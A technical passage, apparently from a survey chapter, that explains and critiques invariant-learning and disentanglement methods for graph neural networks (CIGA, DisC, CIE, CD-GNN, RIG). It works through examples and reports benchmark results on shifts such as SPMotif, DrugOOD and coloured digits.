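Kamath and colleagues give a partial answer for inputs and labels with finitely many values. Suppose the probabilities are analytic functions of the parameters that distinguish the environments, so that their values over any small range determine their values everywhere. Then almost any two environments are enough for the full IRM constraint. If the probabilities are only continuous, even infinitely many environments may not be enough. In their counterexample, the feature that seems invariant has a 10% error rate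 throughout the range the training environments come from, but the rate starts to change just outside that range.

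## How CIGA extracts the invariant part of a graph

Invariance penalties compare environments, so they need a record of which environment each example came from. Graph datasets seldom include one, because deciding how to group molecules, for example, takes expert work. Chen and colleagues (2022) designed CIGA to work without this record by comparing graphs that have the same label. They reasoned that two graphs labeled "house" are more likely to share the house than the shape next to it.

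### One graph through the two networks

Take a house (five nodes, six edges) joined by a single edge to a hexagon (six nodes, six edges), which makes 13 edges in all. CIGA passes this graph through two GNNs. The featurizer runs over the whole graph and computes a vector z for every node. It then scores the edge between nodes i and j from the vectors at its two ends:

M_ij = 1/(1 + e^(−z_i·z_j))

If z_i = (1, 2) and z_j = (1.5, 0.5), the product is 2.5 and the edge scores 0.92. With (1, −1) and (0.5, 1.5), the product is −1 and the score is 0.27. The featurizer keeps a fixed share of the edges, choosing those with the highest scores. With a share of 6/13 it keeps six, which after successful training are the edges of the house. The kept edges and their nodes form the estimated invariant subgraph Ĝ_c, and the other edges form the remainder Ĝ_s. The second network, the classifier, predicts the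 label from Ĝ_c. It uses the scores of the kept edges as weights, so the gradient of the classification loss also reaches the featurizer.

*Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) had already used this scoring rule in a method called DIR. DIR joins each kept subgraph to remainders from other graphs and penalises the variance of the loss across these swaps. CIGA has the same kind of extractor but a different objective.

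The classifier can receive information from outside the kept subgraph. By default, Chen and colleagues gave it the featurizer's vectors as node features. The featurizer computes these vectors from the whole graph, so those for house nodes near the hexagon still contain some information about the hexagon after its edges are dropped. Giving the classifier the original node features instead prevents this.

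### From independence to agreement

CIGA starts from this objective:

maximise I(Ĝ_c; Y) over both networks, such that Ĝ_c is independent of E

The first part, maximizing I(Ĝ_c; Y), is ordinary training. I(Ĝ_c; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Ĝ_c), and the expected cross-entropy loss of any classifier that uses Ĝ_c is at least H(Y|Ĝ_c), so reducing the loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information. On its own, this training can let spurious edges into Ĝ_c. Under FIIF they can replace equally informative house edges, and under PIIF they can add information about Y. The independence condition should prevent both, but E is unobserved.

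Chen and colleagues replace the condition with a property that the true invariant subgraph should have. Two graphs with the same hidden cause C, drawn from different environments, have matching invariant parts, while their spurious parts may differ. Two graphs with different causes, drawn from the same environment, may have matching spurious parts but not matching invariant ones. The right subgraph therefore makes the first pair alike and the second pair unlike. The cause is hidden too, so the label takes its place. This gives CIGAv1:

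maximise I(Ĝ_c; Y),
such that Ĝ_c maximises I(Ĝ_c; G̃_c | Y) among subgraphs of size at most s_c

Here G̃_c is the subgraph that the featurizer extracts from another training graph with the same label. Without the size limit s_c, the featurizer could keep the entire graph and still satisfy the constraint. If every invariant subgraph has exactly size s_c, each hexagon edge in Ĝ_c replaces a house edge, and losing the house edge reduces the agreement between the two subgraphs.

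Taken literally, though, the agreement term I(Ĝ_c; G̃_c | Y) is zero for every featurizer if G̃ is drawn independently from the graphs with the same label, because one subgraph then gives no information about the other once the label is known. The proof of CIGA's guarantee requires the term to be positive, so same-label graphs would have to share something beyond the label, such as the exact value of C. The training loss avoids this problem because it also compares graphs with different labels, measuring how much more alike the subgraphs are within a class than between classes.

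### Giving the remainder something to do

In practice s_c is unknown, and it may vary from graph to graph, as functional groups do in molecules. CIGAv2 drops the size limit and adds a term for the remainder:

maximise I(Ĝ_c; Y) + I(Ĝ_s; Y),
such that Ĝ_c maximises I(Ĝ_c; G̃_c | Y), and I(Ĝ_s; Y) ≤ I(Ĝ_c; Y)

If the featurizer moves the hexagon into Ĝ_c, the remainder loses the hexagon's information about the label, and the new term falls. The inequality is meant to prevent the opposite mistake, putting the house in the remainder.

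In the two-feature example, the added term makes the objective higher when the invariant and spurious pieces are separated. In the pooled data, the invariant piece carries 0.19 bits about the label, the spurious piece carries 0.39, and the two together carry 0.49. Keeping both pieces and leaving the remainder empty therefore gives an objective of 0.49 bits, while separating them gives 0.19 + 0.39 = 0.58 bits.

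This objective can select the wrong subgraph when the spurious part is repeated. Suppose the invariant part disagrees with the label 10% of the time and the spurious part 25%, and every graph contains two identical copies of the spurious part. With the correct split, the kept subgraph carries 0.53 bits and the remainder 0.19, a total of 0.72. Moving one copy into the kept subgraph raises its information to 0.60 bits, while the remainder still carries 0.19 because it has the other copy. The total is now 0.79, so the contaminated subgraph scores higher than the correct one. The proof misses this case because it uses the information the moved part carries alone in place of the information it adds to the rest of the remainder, and these differ when the parts repeat one another. Such repetition is common in graphs. For instance, if a colour marks every node, any few nodes reveal it.

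### The losses, with one worked batch

For training, CIGA needs quantities that it can compute from a batch of graphs. It replaces the agreement term with a contrastive loss, which pulls representations of same-label subgraphs together and pushes the others apart. For an anchor a, a positive p with the same label and negatives n₁, n₂, … with other labels, the loss is

L = −log [ e^φ(a,p) / ( e^φ(a,p) + Σ e^φ(a,nᵢ) ) ]

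where φ is the cosine similarity between two subgraph vectors, which runs from −1 to 1. Let the anchor be a house with a hexagon, and suppose the batch contains one other house graph and two graphs with a different motif, the "crane". The similarities below are invented, but they are what one would expect from a featurizer that keeps the motif and from one that keeps the attached shape:

| Compared with the anchor | Motif kept | Attached shape kept |
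|---|---|---|
| Positive: house with ladder | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Negative: crane with hexagon | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Negative: crane with wheel | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Loss | 0.578 | 1.378 |

When the featurizer keeps the motif, the exponentials are 2.460 for the positive and 1.105 and 0.819 for the negatives. The positive's share is 2.460/4.383 = 0.561, so the loss is −log 0.561 = 0.578. When it keeps the attached shape, the positive's share is 1.105/4.383 = 0.252, and the loss is 1.378. In this example, that is worse than giving every graph the same vector, which has a loss of log 3, or 1.099.

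This batch is favourable because the positive has a different attached shape from the anchor and one negative has the same one. If both houses had hexagons attached and both cranes had ladders, the attached shape would separate the classes as well as the motif does. Which subgraph has the lower average loss depends on how often graphs of the same class share their spurious part.

For the remainder, CIGAv2 trains a separate small classifier on Ĝ_s and counts its loss only on graphs where it does no better than the main classifier. The total loss over N graphs is

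R_c + α·L + β·(1/N) Σ R_s,i · [R_c,i ≤ R_s,i]

where R_c,i and R_s,i are the losses on graph i from the kept subgraph and the remainder, R_c is the average of the former, and the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the main classifier's losses on three graphs are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the remainder's are 0.7, 0.4 and 1.2. The second graph drops out, and the last term is β·(0.7 + 1.2)/3, or 0.63β. This pushes the remainder to become as predictive as the kept subgraph but no more so. CIGAv1 omits the term. (In their appendix, Chen and colleagues print the inequality the other way round in one formula and leave out the contrastive loss's minus sign in the total. The version here follows their main text.)

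### What the guarantee assumes

Theorem 3.1 of the CIGA paper states that every solution of CIGAv1 or CIGAv2 gives a GNN with the smallest possible worst-case risk over all environments. Its conditions are:

- The graphs follow the causal model with C, S and E, in its FIIF or PIIF form.
- The functions that build G_c from C, and G from G_c and G_s, are invertible, so an observed graph has only one decomposition.
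- Each training environment supplies the same number of graphs. Otherwise most same-label pairs could come from one large environment and share its spurious part.
- For CIGAv1, every invariant subgraph has the known size s_c.
- The entropy condition, H(C|Y) ≤ H(S|Y), holds.

The proof also assumes that I(C;Y) = H(Y), so C determines the label exactly. This is a strong requirement for measured data, and under PIIF it removes the reason for wanting S.

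The entropy condition matters most in CIGAv2, where it is supposed to ensure that the correct split satisfies I(Ĝ_s; Y) ≤ I(Ĝ_c; Y). In deriving this, Chen and colleagues write I(C;Y) as H(Y) − H(C|Y), but the mutual information is H(C) − H(C|Y). Their step is valid if H(C) is at least as large as H(S), but can fail otherwise. In the two-feature example, suppose the spurious piece also comes in four sizes, chosen at random for each graph. This adds two bits to H(S|Y), raising it to 2.61, above the invariant piece's 0.81, so the entropy condition now holds. But the spurious piece still carries 0.39 bits about the label and the invariant piece only 0.19, so the correct split violates the inequality. The entropy condition shows which part predicts the label better only when H(C) and H(S) are about equal.

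### When the spurious subgraph agrees better

The original two-feature example, without the extra sizes, violates the entropy condition. Two graphs with the same label have the same invariant piece if both copies of the label are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. For the spurious piece, with its pooled error rate of 15%, the probability is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. The contrastive loss therefore favors the spurious piece, because graphs of the same class agree on it more often than on the invariant piece, and graphs of different classes agree on it less often (25.5% of the time, compared with 37.5%).

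Suppose the featurizer keeps one piece and represents its two forms by opposite vectors, so that every similarity is 1 or −1. Averaged over all batches of one anchor, one positive and two negatives, the contrastive loss is 0.82 for the spurious piece and 1.10 for the invariant one, and 1.10 is no better than the loss from giving every graph the same vector. A smaller angle between the two vectors lowers the invariant piece's loss, but only to about 1.02. The ordinary classification loss is also lower for the spurious piece, because that piece predicts the label better. Both terms in CIGAv1 are therefore lower for the wrong subgraph, and a larger α widens the gap.

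CIGAv2 does not fix this. Its objective is 0.58 bits whichever piece the featurizer keeps, so the choice between them depends on the inequality. Keeping the invariant piece violates the inequality, because the remainder then carries 0.39 bits and the kept subgraph only 0.19, while the swapped solution satisfies it.

Even with perfect environment labels and before any of these approximations, CIGA's first objective would choose the spurious piece here. The piece takes each of its two forms half the time in both environments, so by itself it is independent of E and satisfies the objective's constraint. Only its relation to the label changes, and independence between Ĝ_c and E does not test that relation. IRM's constraint does, because it compares the expected label given the representation across environments.

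Chen and colleagues (2023), who designed CIGA, now describe it as limited to cases where H(S|Y) exceeds H(C|Y). They note that in practice it is usually unknown whether C or S is more strongly correlated with Y.

### Subgraphs the encoder cannot tell apart

Even if the entropy condition holds, CIGA can separate only subgraphs that its GNN encoder can distinguish. According to Chen and colleagues, the featurizer fails if the encoder gives the same vector to G_c and to G_c with part of G_s added, and the classifier fails if the encoder gives the same vector to the invariant subgraphs of two different classes.

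Both can happen with very simple shapes. Suppose all nodes start with the same features. Every node has two neighbours in both a hexagon and a pair of separate triangles, so a standard GNN gives all the nodes in both graphs identical vectors, however many layers it has. Both graphs have six nodes, so neither a sum nor a mean over the nodes can separate them. If one class had a hexagon as its motif and the other had two triangles, no training objective could help the GNN tell them apart. A mean readout also gives the same vector for a triangle alone as for a triangle plus an unconnected hexagon. The contrastive loss would then be equal with and without the hexagon, so training would not favour removing it.

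A more expressive encoder can separate such cases, but the experiments with ordinary training showed that it does not by itself make a network rely on the invariant part. Most of the experiments below used a three-layer GNN with a mean readout.

### Results on artificial graphs

*Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* introduced SPMotif, the benchmark behind the motif accuracies quoted earlier. The benchmark combines three motifs (house, cycle and crane) with three bases (tree, ladder and wheel). In the training data, each motif occurs with its preferred base with probability b and with each of the other two with probability (1 − b)/2. In the test data, motifs and bases combine at random. For the CIGA experiments, Chen and colleagues generated 9,000 training graphs and 3,000 each for validation and testing. Besides this structural version, they made a "mixed" version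 in which all of a graph's node features take a single value that matches the graph's label with probability b.

The label names the motif, so H(C|Y) is zero. Even at b = 0.9, the label leaves 0.57 bits of uncertainty about the base. SPMotif therefore satisfies the entropy condition, and it tests CIGA on favourable ground. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over five runs:

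| Method | Structural, b = 0.33 | Structural, b = 0.60 | Structural, b = 0.90 | Mixed, b = 0.90 | Average of all six settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.5 ± 3.5 | 55.5 ± 4.8 | 49.6 ± 4.6 | 41.4 ± 3.3 | 52.24 |
| ASAP | 64.9 ± 13.8 | 64.9 ± 10.6 | 57.3 ± 14.5 | 50.5 ± 4.9 | 60.69 |
| CNC | 70.4 ± 2.6 | 66.8 ± 9.4 | 50.3 ± 10.7 | 41.6 ± 1.9 | 59.01 |
| CIGAv1 | 71.1 ± 3.6 | 63.2 ± 9.6 | 51.8 ± 7.3 | 49.0 ± 9.9 | 62.33 |
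| CIGAv2 | 77.3 ± 9.1 | 69.3 ± 3.1 | 63.4 ± 7.4 | 54.3 ± 5.4 | 67.92 |

ASAP is a GNN that selects parts of a graph but has no invariance objective, and CNC uses a contrastive loss without extracting a subgraph. Each improves on ERM by about seven or eight points on average. CIGAv2, which combines subgraph extraction with a contrastive loss, improves on ERM by nearly 16 points, a large gain for 2022. It is still about 21 points below the 88.7% reached by an oracle, which is ERM trained on randomly shuffled data.

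It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from removing the spurious base. At b = 0.33 every base is equally likely, so there is practically no association to exploit, yet ERM is 29 points below the oracle and CIGAv2 is 18 points above ERM. The likely cause is the shift in graph size. The fall in accuracy from b = 0.33 to b = 0.90 better measures the effect of the bias. In the structural version, it is 9.9 points for ERM and 13.9 for CIGAv2. The standard deviations are as high as nine points, so these two falls are hard to tell apart. CIGAv2 is more accurate than ERM at every level of bias, but the falls give no sign that it is less sensitive to the bias.

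The kept subgraphs also cannot have contained only the motif. Chen and colleagues kept 25% of the edges on SPMotif, whose graphs have 66 edges on average, so the featurizer keeps about 16. A house has six edges, so at least ten of the kept edges in a typical house graph must come from outside the motif. In the mixed version, even a perfect extractor would leave the shortcut in place, because the motif's nodes carry the biased feature.

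Results on this benchmark also depend heavily on the protocol. In the DIR experiments, ERM scored 43.0% on balanced data and DIR scored 47.0%, and DIR beat ERM at every level of bias. In the CIGA experiments, DIR averaged 51.1%, slightly below ERM. Chen and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to DIR's published code, which uses the network from the last training epoch rather than the one with the best validation result.

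### Molecules and sentences

DrugOOD is a benchmark for predicting whether a small molecule binds to a protein. Its training and test molecules differ in laboratory assay, scaffold (the core structure) or size. The measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen active molecule gets a higher score than a randomly chosen inactive one, so guessing gives 50%. The other two datasets, Graph-SST5 and Twitter, consist of sentences converted into graphs for sentiment classification, which is measured by accuracy. Each word is a node, and a syntactic parser supplies the edges.

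| Dataset | ERM | IRM, random environments | CIGAv2 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrugOOD, assay | 71.8 ± 0.3 | 72.1 ± 0.5 | 73.2 ± 0.4 | 85.6 |
| DrugOOD, scaffold | 68.9 ± 0.6 | 68.7 ± 0.7 | 69.7 ± 0.3 | 84.7 |
| DrugOOD, size | 66.7 ± 1.1 | 66.5 ± 0.4 | 67.8 ± 0.8 | 85.8 |
| Graph-SST5 | 43.9 ± 1.7 | 43.7 ± 1.3 | 45.3 ± 1.3 | 48.2 |
| Twitter | 60.8 ± 2.1 | 63.5 ± 1.2 | 64.5 ± 2.0 | 64.2 |

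CIGAv2 had the best average in every row. On the molecules, it beat ERM by about one point, which closes between 5% and 10% of the 14- to 19-point gap to the oracle. It was also much slower, taking 46 seconds per epoch on the scaffold data, compared with 8 for ERM. When Chen and colleagues trained only on molecules from the largest assay, CIGAv2 still beat ERM by a point (64.3 to 63.3, with a standard deviation of 2.7 for ERM). That training set had only one assay environment, which makes it doubtful that the gain comes from finding what stays constant across assays.

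The sentence results are weaker evidence about shortcuts. The split sorts sentences by how many connections their words have on average. On Graph-SST5, models train on the sparser half and are tested on the densest fifth, and on Twitter the order is reversed. The training and test data therefore differ, but nothing shows that connectivity predicts sentiment in the training set, so there may be no shortcut to remove. The 1.4-point gain on Graph-SST5 is smaller than ERM's standard deviation, and on Twitter, IRM with meaningless environments achieves most of CIGAv2's gain. Also, the node features come from BERT, a pretrained language model, so each word's vector already reflects the rest of the sentence. Leaving an actor's name out of the subgraph would not remove the name's influence on the vectors of the remaining words.

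On four older datasets of molecules and proteins, models were trained on the smaller half of the graphs and tested on the largest tenth. They were scored by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random ones. ERM averaged 0.20, CIGAv1 0.29 and CIGAv2 0.27, while the best of the GNNs built for size shifts reached 0.25. In the PROTEINS dataset, the class balance changed along with size, as one class makes up 42% of the small graphs and 90% of the largest ones.

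None of these comparisons tests IRM, V-REx or IB-IRM as their designers intended. Chen and colleagues gave all three methods two random halves of the training data as environments. A spurious feature has the same error rate in both halves, apart from sampling noise, so it looks invariant. In the two-feature example, the IRMv1 derivative for the pooled spurious-only classifier is 1.735 × (0.85 − 0.85) = 0. SPMotif allowed no better choice of environments, since each training set has a single level of bias. The assay data could have been split by assay, because the experiment on the largest assay required knowing which assay each molecule came from. The tables therefore show that CIGA does better than invariance penalties that lack environment information. How it compares with penalties that have this information remains open.

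### Coloured digits as graphs

CMNIST-SP turns each coloured digit image from the IRM experiments into a graph of "superpixels", small patches of similar pixels. In the validation and test data, the colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time. The training data have the same pooled error rates as the two-feature example, so CMNIST-SP violates the entropy condition and is outside CIGA's guarantee. The violation is larger if we count individual digits, because each class contains five of them. Given the label, about 3.1 bits of uncertainty then remain about the digit and 0.61 bits about the colour. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the spurious correlation is stronger than the invariant signal in this dataset, but they mention it as a reason for changing the classifier's inputs and don't connect it to the entropy condition.

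Edge selection is also poorly suited to separating a digit's shape from its colour, because the same patches carry both. In any case, the featurizer kept 80% of the edges.

ERM scored 13.96% on the test set, close to the 10% that colour alone would give, and CIGAv2 scored 44.91%, the highest of all the methods. The 31-point gain over ERM is the largest in the paper, but the two classes are roughly equal in size, so 44.91% is worse than random guessing. CIGAv2 reduced the network's reliance on colour without producing a useful classifier of digits. The oracle's 62.1% is not a reliable ceiling, because if the shuffle pooled the training, validation and test images, colour alone would be right 60% of the time, and the oracle may have learned little about shape.

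Model selection probably explains part of the gain. The validation images have the reversed colours of the test set, and Chen and colleagues used them to choose the stopping point and the loss weights. For this dataset they also searched values of β up to 32, instead of the usual 4, and gave the classifier the original node features because the featurizer's vectors led it to overfit to colour. A validation set with reversed colours favours any setting that weakens the shortcut, whatever the objective. IRM scored 31.6% and IB-IRM 39.9% with random environments that contained no information about colour. CIGAv1, which lacks the remainder term, averaged 19.8% with a standard deviation of 17.1, so its result depended heavily on the random seed.

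## Splitting a representation into a causal and a spurious branch

CIGA fails on the two-feature example because the spurious piece predicts the label better than the invariant piece. Disentanglement methods assume this situation. They split a representation into one part meant for causal features and another meant for spurious ones, and treat whatever a network learns most easily as spurious. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed a graph version, DisC, in *Debiasing Graph Neural Networks via Learning Disentangled Causal Substructure*.

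Their main test case turns handwritten digits into graphs of superpixels. Each of the ten digits has an assigned background colour. The bias degree is the share of training images that show the digit on its assigned colour, and the rest have random colours. Unlike in the two-feature example, the digit determines the label exactly, so a network could ignore colour without losing accuracy. Ordinary GNNs still relied on colour. Their accuracy was close to the bias degree on test images with the same colour bias, and on images with random colours it fell steeply as the bias grew.

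### A mask and two losses

DisC scores the edge between nodes i and j with a small neural network (MLP) that reads the raw features x of both nodes:

α_ij = MLP([x_i, x_j]), c_ij = 1/(1 + e^(−α_ij)), b_ij = 1 − c_ij

An edge with c = 0.9 has weight 0.9 in the causal subgraph and 0.1 in the spurious one, whereas CIGA assigns each edge entirely to one subgraph. One GNN encodes the causal subgraph as a vector z_c, and another encodes the spurious subgraph as z_b. Two linear classifiers each predict the label from the concatenated vector z = [z_c; z_b], but each classifier's loss updates only its own encoder.

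So far the two branches are interchangeable, and only their losses tell them apart. The spurious branch uses generalised cross-entropy,

GCE = (1 − p^q)/q,

where p is the probability it assigns to the correct label and q is a number between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, the value Fan and colleagues used, the factor is 0.93 at p = 0.9 and 0.20 at p = 0.1. Examples that the branch already predicts well therefore dominate its training. If it picks up colour first, it becomes more and more of a colour detector.

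The causal branch uses ordinary cross-entropy, multiplied for each graph by the weight

W = CE_b/(CE_b + CE_c),

where CE_b and CE_c are the cross-entropy losses of the spurious and causal classifiers. Take a zero on red, its assigned colour, and a zero on green, the colour assigned to the digit one. The probabilities here are invented, and the causal classifier is still undecided, giving the correct label a probability of 0.5 in both cases:

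| Graph | Spurious branch's p | CE_b | CE_c | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero on red (bias-aligned) | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.693 | 0.069 |
| Zero on green (bias-conflicting) | 0.05 | 2.996 | 0.693 | 0.812 |

The conflicting graph gets about 12 times the weight of the aligned one. At a bias degree of 0.9, about 91% of the training images are aligned, because a random colour is sometimes the assigned one. The weighting reduces the aligned images' share to 46% of the total weight. But with ten colours, the association would vanish only if that share fell to 10%, which would take a weight ratio of about 91.

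### Swapping the spurious vectors

To break the rest of the association, DisC shuffles the vectors z_b within each batch. It might join z_c from the zero on red to z_b from a one on green. The causal classifier's target is then "zero", the label of the graph that supplied z_c, while the spurious classifier's target is "one", the label of the graph that supplied z_b. Colour still predicts the target of the spurious classifier, but it no longer predicts that of the causal one. The full loss is

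W·CE_c + GCE + λ·(the same two terms on the swapped pairs),

with λ = 10. The swapped pairs enter only after 100 of the 200 training epochs, because swapping makes sense only once the vectors hold different things. (DIR and a related method, GREA, also recombine graphs, but they exchange subgraphs in order to create environments.)

Fan and colleagues tested DisC on digits, clothing and Japanese characters, each with ten classes and coloured backgrounds. In the table, GCN is a standard GNN. LDD is the image method from which DisC takes its losses and its swap, here with a GCN encoder and no edge mask. The figures are accuracies in per cent on test images with random colours, averaged over four runs:

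| Data | Bias degree | GCN | LDD | DisC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.80 | 50.4 | 65.0 | 82.6 |
| Digits | 0.95 | 13.5 | 46.8 | 63.5 |
| Clothing | 0.80 | 63.6 | 63.9 | 66.9 |
| Clothing | 0.95 | 47.7 | 62.3 | 63.9 |
| Characters | 0.80 | 38.5 | 42.4 | 55.5 |
| Characters | 0.95 | 20.7 | 33.1 | 36.6 |

DisC also beat the plain network when built on two other GNNs, except in one setting where it was 0.2 points behind. On digits with colours absent from training, it scored 65.5% at the highest bias, compared with 11.9% for GCN. The edge mask accounts for much of the gain on digits, though on clothing at the highest bias LDD did nearly as well without it. However, Fan and colleagues adjusted the learning rate using validation images with a bias degree of only 0.5, which a practitioner with uniformly biased data would not have.

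### What the swap has to do with causal adjustment

A causal argument for swapping appears in *Causality and Independence Enhancement for Biased Node Classification* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023). It treats the spurious feature S as a confounder of the causal feature C and the label Y. The "backdoor" path C ← S → Y then adds an association between C and Y that C did not cause. Writing do(C) for setting C by intervention, we can remove it in three steps:

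P(Y | do(C)) = Σ_s P(Y | do(C), s)·P(s | do(C))
= Σ_s P(Y | C, s)·P(s | do(C))
= Σ_s P(Y | C, s)·P(s)

The first line averages over the values of S. The second holds because conditioning on s closes the backdoor path, so setting C and observing C give the same distribution of Y. The third holds because S is not an effect of C, so intervening on C does not change the distribution of S. Ordinary prediction uses the same average with P(s | C) in place of P(s).

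Suppose two hospitals have equal numbers of patients. A recorded symptom leads to a diagnosis with probability 0.9 at the first hospital and 0.5 at the second, and 80% of the patients with the symptom are at the first. Ordinary prediction gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. The backdoor adjustment weights the hospitals equally because they have equal numbers of patients, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70.

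This sum cannot be computed directly when S is an unobserved, continuous vector, so random pairing uses samples instead. The spurious vector of a randomly chosen example is a draw from P(s) regardless of C, and averaging the training loss over many such draws replaces the sum.

However, this approximation can be inaccurate. Each swapped pair keeps the label of the example that supplied C, and that label arose with the old value of S. Given C, the label is independent of the new value. The best prediction on swapped pairs is therefore P(Y | C) for every s, which is 0.82 rather than 0.70 in the hospital example. Getting 0.70 would require learning P(Y | C, s) from real pairs and then averaging the predictions over random values of s. Training on swapped pairs makes the classifier ignore S, which is useful, but it doesn't remove the confounding between C and Y. The two procedures agree when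 C determines Y exactly, as it does for the coloured digits.

The backdoor adjustment itself is wrong if the label generates S, as under PIIF. In the two-feature example, suppose the invariant feature causes the label. Setting that feature to +1 makes the label +1 with probability 0.75, but the backdoor formula gives (0.944 + 0.346)/2 = 0.645, because it treats S as a cause of the label when S is an effect. Random pairing, the sampling shortcut meant to approximate the formula, gives the correct 0.75.

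### Single nodes in a network

In a citation network, each node is a paper, each link is a citation, and the label is the paper's field. An example is now one node, so there is no separate graph to cut in two, and the node's vector already contains its neighbours' features. Any kind of bias, in the features or in the links, ends up in that vector. The method of Chen, Wang and colleagues, called CIE, therefore splits the vector. After one GNN layer has computed a vector h for each node, an MLP computes a number m between 0 and 1, and

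h_c = m·h, h_s = (1 − m)·h.

Another GNN layer predicts the labels from the h_c vectors. For the backdoor term, CIE adds the h_s of a randomly chosen node to h_c before that layer and keeps the original node's label. A third term penalises statistical dependence between the h_c and h_s vectors by comparing how similar each pair of nodes is in h_c with how similar the same pair is in h_s. Given a suitable measure of similarity, this term is zero if the two sets of vectors are independent.

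The mask m splits a node's vector h into a causal vector mh and a spurious vector (1 − m)h, so it cannot separate two features of the same node. With h = (2, 4) and m = 0.75, the causal vector is (1.5, 3) and the spurious vector is (0.5, 1). They point in the same direction, so if the second coordinate encodes a shortcut, both vectors contain it. The mask can still make one node count for more than another when the next layer adds up the neighbours. The two vectors cannot be exactly independent unless every node's vector points in the same direction, in which case very little information is left.

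CIE did improve accuracy. On Cora, a network of 2,708 papers, Chen, Wang and colleagues created label-selection bias by preferring training nodes whose labels differ from their neighbours', and structural bias by deleting random links from the training graph. GAT is a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs, at the strongest level of each bias:

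| Training data | GCN | GCN with CIE | GAT | GAT with CIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added bias | 78.3 | 80.6 | 80.3 | 82.3 |
| Label selection | 71.0 | 72.9 | 73.8 | 76.3 |
| Structural | 69.9 | 74.4 | 74.3 | 78.3 |
| Both | 63.0 | 65.2 | 69.7 | 72.1 |

CIE gained about two points both with no added bias and under label selection, which suggests that it improves training in general more than it removes a shortcut. Its gains were larger under structural bias, but that bias came from deleting links at random, which does not create a feature that predicts the label in training and fails elsewhere.

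### Neighbourhoods as shortcuts

Citations mostly link papers in the same field, but in some other networks linked nodes tend to differ, a property called heterophily. For example, a telephone scammer calls many legitimate customers and few other scammers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inductive Subgraphs as Shortcuts* that GNNs fail on heterophilic networks because they rely on recurring neighbourhood patterns, such as a cycle whose nodes usually share a label.

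Their evidence comes from artificial graphs with cycles, grids or houses attached to a larger base. They relabelled nodes step by step so that neighbours more often had different labels. On the graph with cycles, GCN's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 54.5% as the share of links between nodes with different labels rose from about 10% to 50%. A program that highlights influential edges showed that the network still used the cycle when it made mistakes. But relabelling also changes the task. The shape of the neighbourhood predicted the original labels almost perfectly and may predict the new ones less well, in which case accuracy would fall even if the network used no shortcut.

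Their method, CD-GNN, treats each node's neighbourhood as a small graph and applies the DisC recipe to it: two encoders, the same pair of losses, the same weight W and the same swap. It adds a mask on node features, which DisC lacks, and a dependence penalty like CIE's. Wang and colleagues tested it on seven networks, five of them strongly heterophilic, using 60% of the nodes for training. CD-GNN had the highest accuracy on six:

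- On Squirrel, a heterophilic network of 5,201 nodes, it scored 59.0%, compared with 50.2% for GCN, the next best.
- On Chameleon it scored 67.6%, and the next best method 63.0%.
- On Cornell, which has only 183 nodes, it scored 73.0% and lost to a method with 79.3%.
- On Questions it scored 97.20%, but three standard GNNs all scored exactly 97.18% with no variation between runs, which probably means that they always predicted the larger class.

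CIE did poorly in this comparison. With GCN as its base, it scored 58.0% on Chameleon, below plain GCN's 60.3%, and it ran out of memory on three of the seven networks.

The training and test nodes came from the same networks, with no constructed shift between them, so these figures are not OOD accuracies. They show that a two-branch network can fit heterophilic data well, but not whether it dropped any spurious features. The accompanying theorem does not establish this either, because it assumes that training has already achieved the intended separation, with the causal branch depending only slightly on the shortcut and the other branch having captured the harmful pattern.

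### Information that both subgraphs share

CIGAv2 rewards all the information that the remainder of the graph carries about the label. Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta (2025), in *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information*, reward only the part that the two subgraphs have in common. Their method, RIG, uses partial information decomposition, which splits the information that two variables A and B jointly carry about Y into four non-negative parts:

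I(Y; A, B) = Uni(A) + Uni(B) + Red + Syn

Uni(A) is the information about Y that only A provides, Red (redundancy) is the information that A and B each provide alone, and Syn (synergy) is the information available only when both are known. Formally, Uni(A) is the minimum of I(Y; A | B) over all joint distributions of Y, A and B that keep the joint distribution of Y and A, and that of Y and B, unchanged. Redundancy is then I(Y; A) − Uni(A).

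Under FIIF, the spurious part adds nothing once C is known, so everything it reveals about the label is redundant. Halder and colleagues argue that rewarding its total information, as CIGAv2 does, can therefore pull unique information into the remainder that belongs in the invariant subgraph. They also drop CIGAv2's inequality, because under PIIF the spurious part may well be the better predictor. Their objective is

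maximise I(Ĝ_c; Y) + Red(Y : Ĝ_c, Ĝ_s),

with a contrastive constraint borrowed from GALA, a method that infers environments. An "assistant" network trained with ERM first predicts every label. The constraint then asks for agreement between the extracted subgraphs of same-label graphs when the assistant was right about one and wrong about the other.

The two-feature example shows how much the objective depends on that constraint. The invariant feature is wrong 25% of the time, as a copy of the spurious feature with one seventh of its signs flipped would be, so its unique information is zero by the formal definition. Of the 0.49 bits that the two features carry together, 0.19 are redundant, 0.20 are unique to the spurious feature and 0.10 are synergy. The correct split scores 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38 on the objective, while the swapped split, with the spurious feature in Ĝ_c, scores 0.39 + 0.19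 = 0.58. Redundancy is the same whichever subgraph is called causal, so it cannot be used to distinguish the two splits.

In training, RIG first warms up with the ordinary classification loss and then alternates between two steps:

1. With the extractor frozen, two auxiliary encoders learn to produce matching outputs from Ĝ_c and Ĝ_s that predict the label. This estimates a lower bound on the redundancy.
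2. With those encoders frozen, the extractor and the main classifier minimise the loss from Ĝ_c, the loss from Ĝ_s and the contrastive loss.

The bound can be very loose. If the two outputs had to match exactly, the bound in the two-feature example would be zero. The two features sometimes disagree for either label, so only a constant output would always match. In practice the match is approximate. The second step also omits the matching term, so its loss does not limit the remainder's contribution to shared information.

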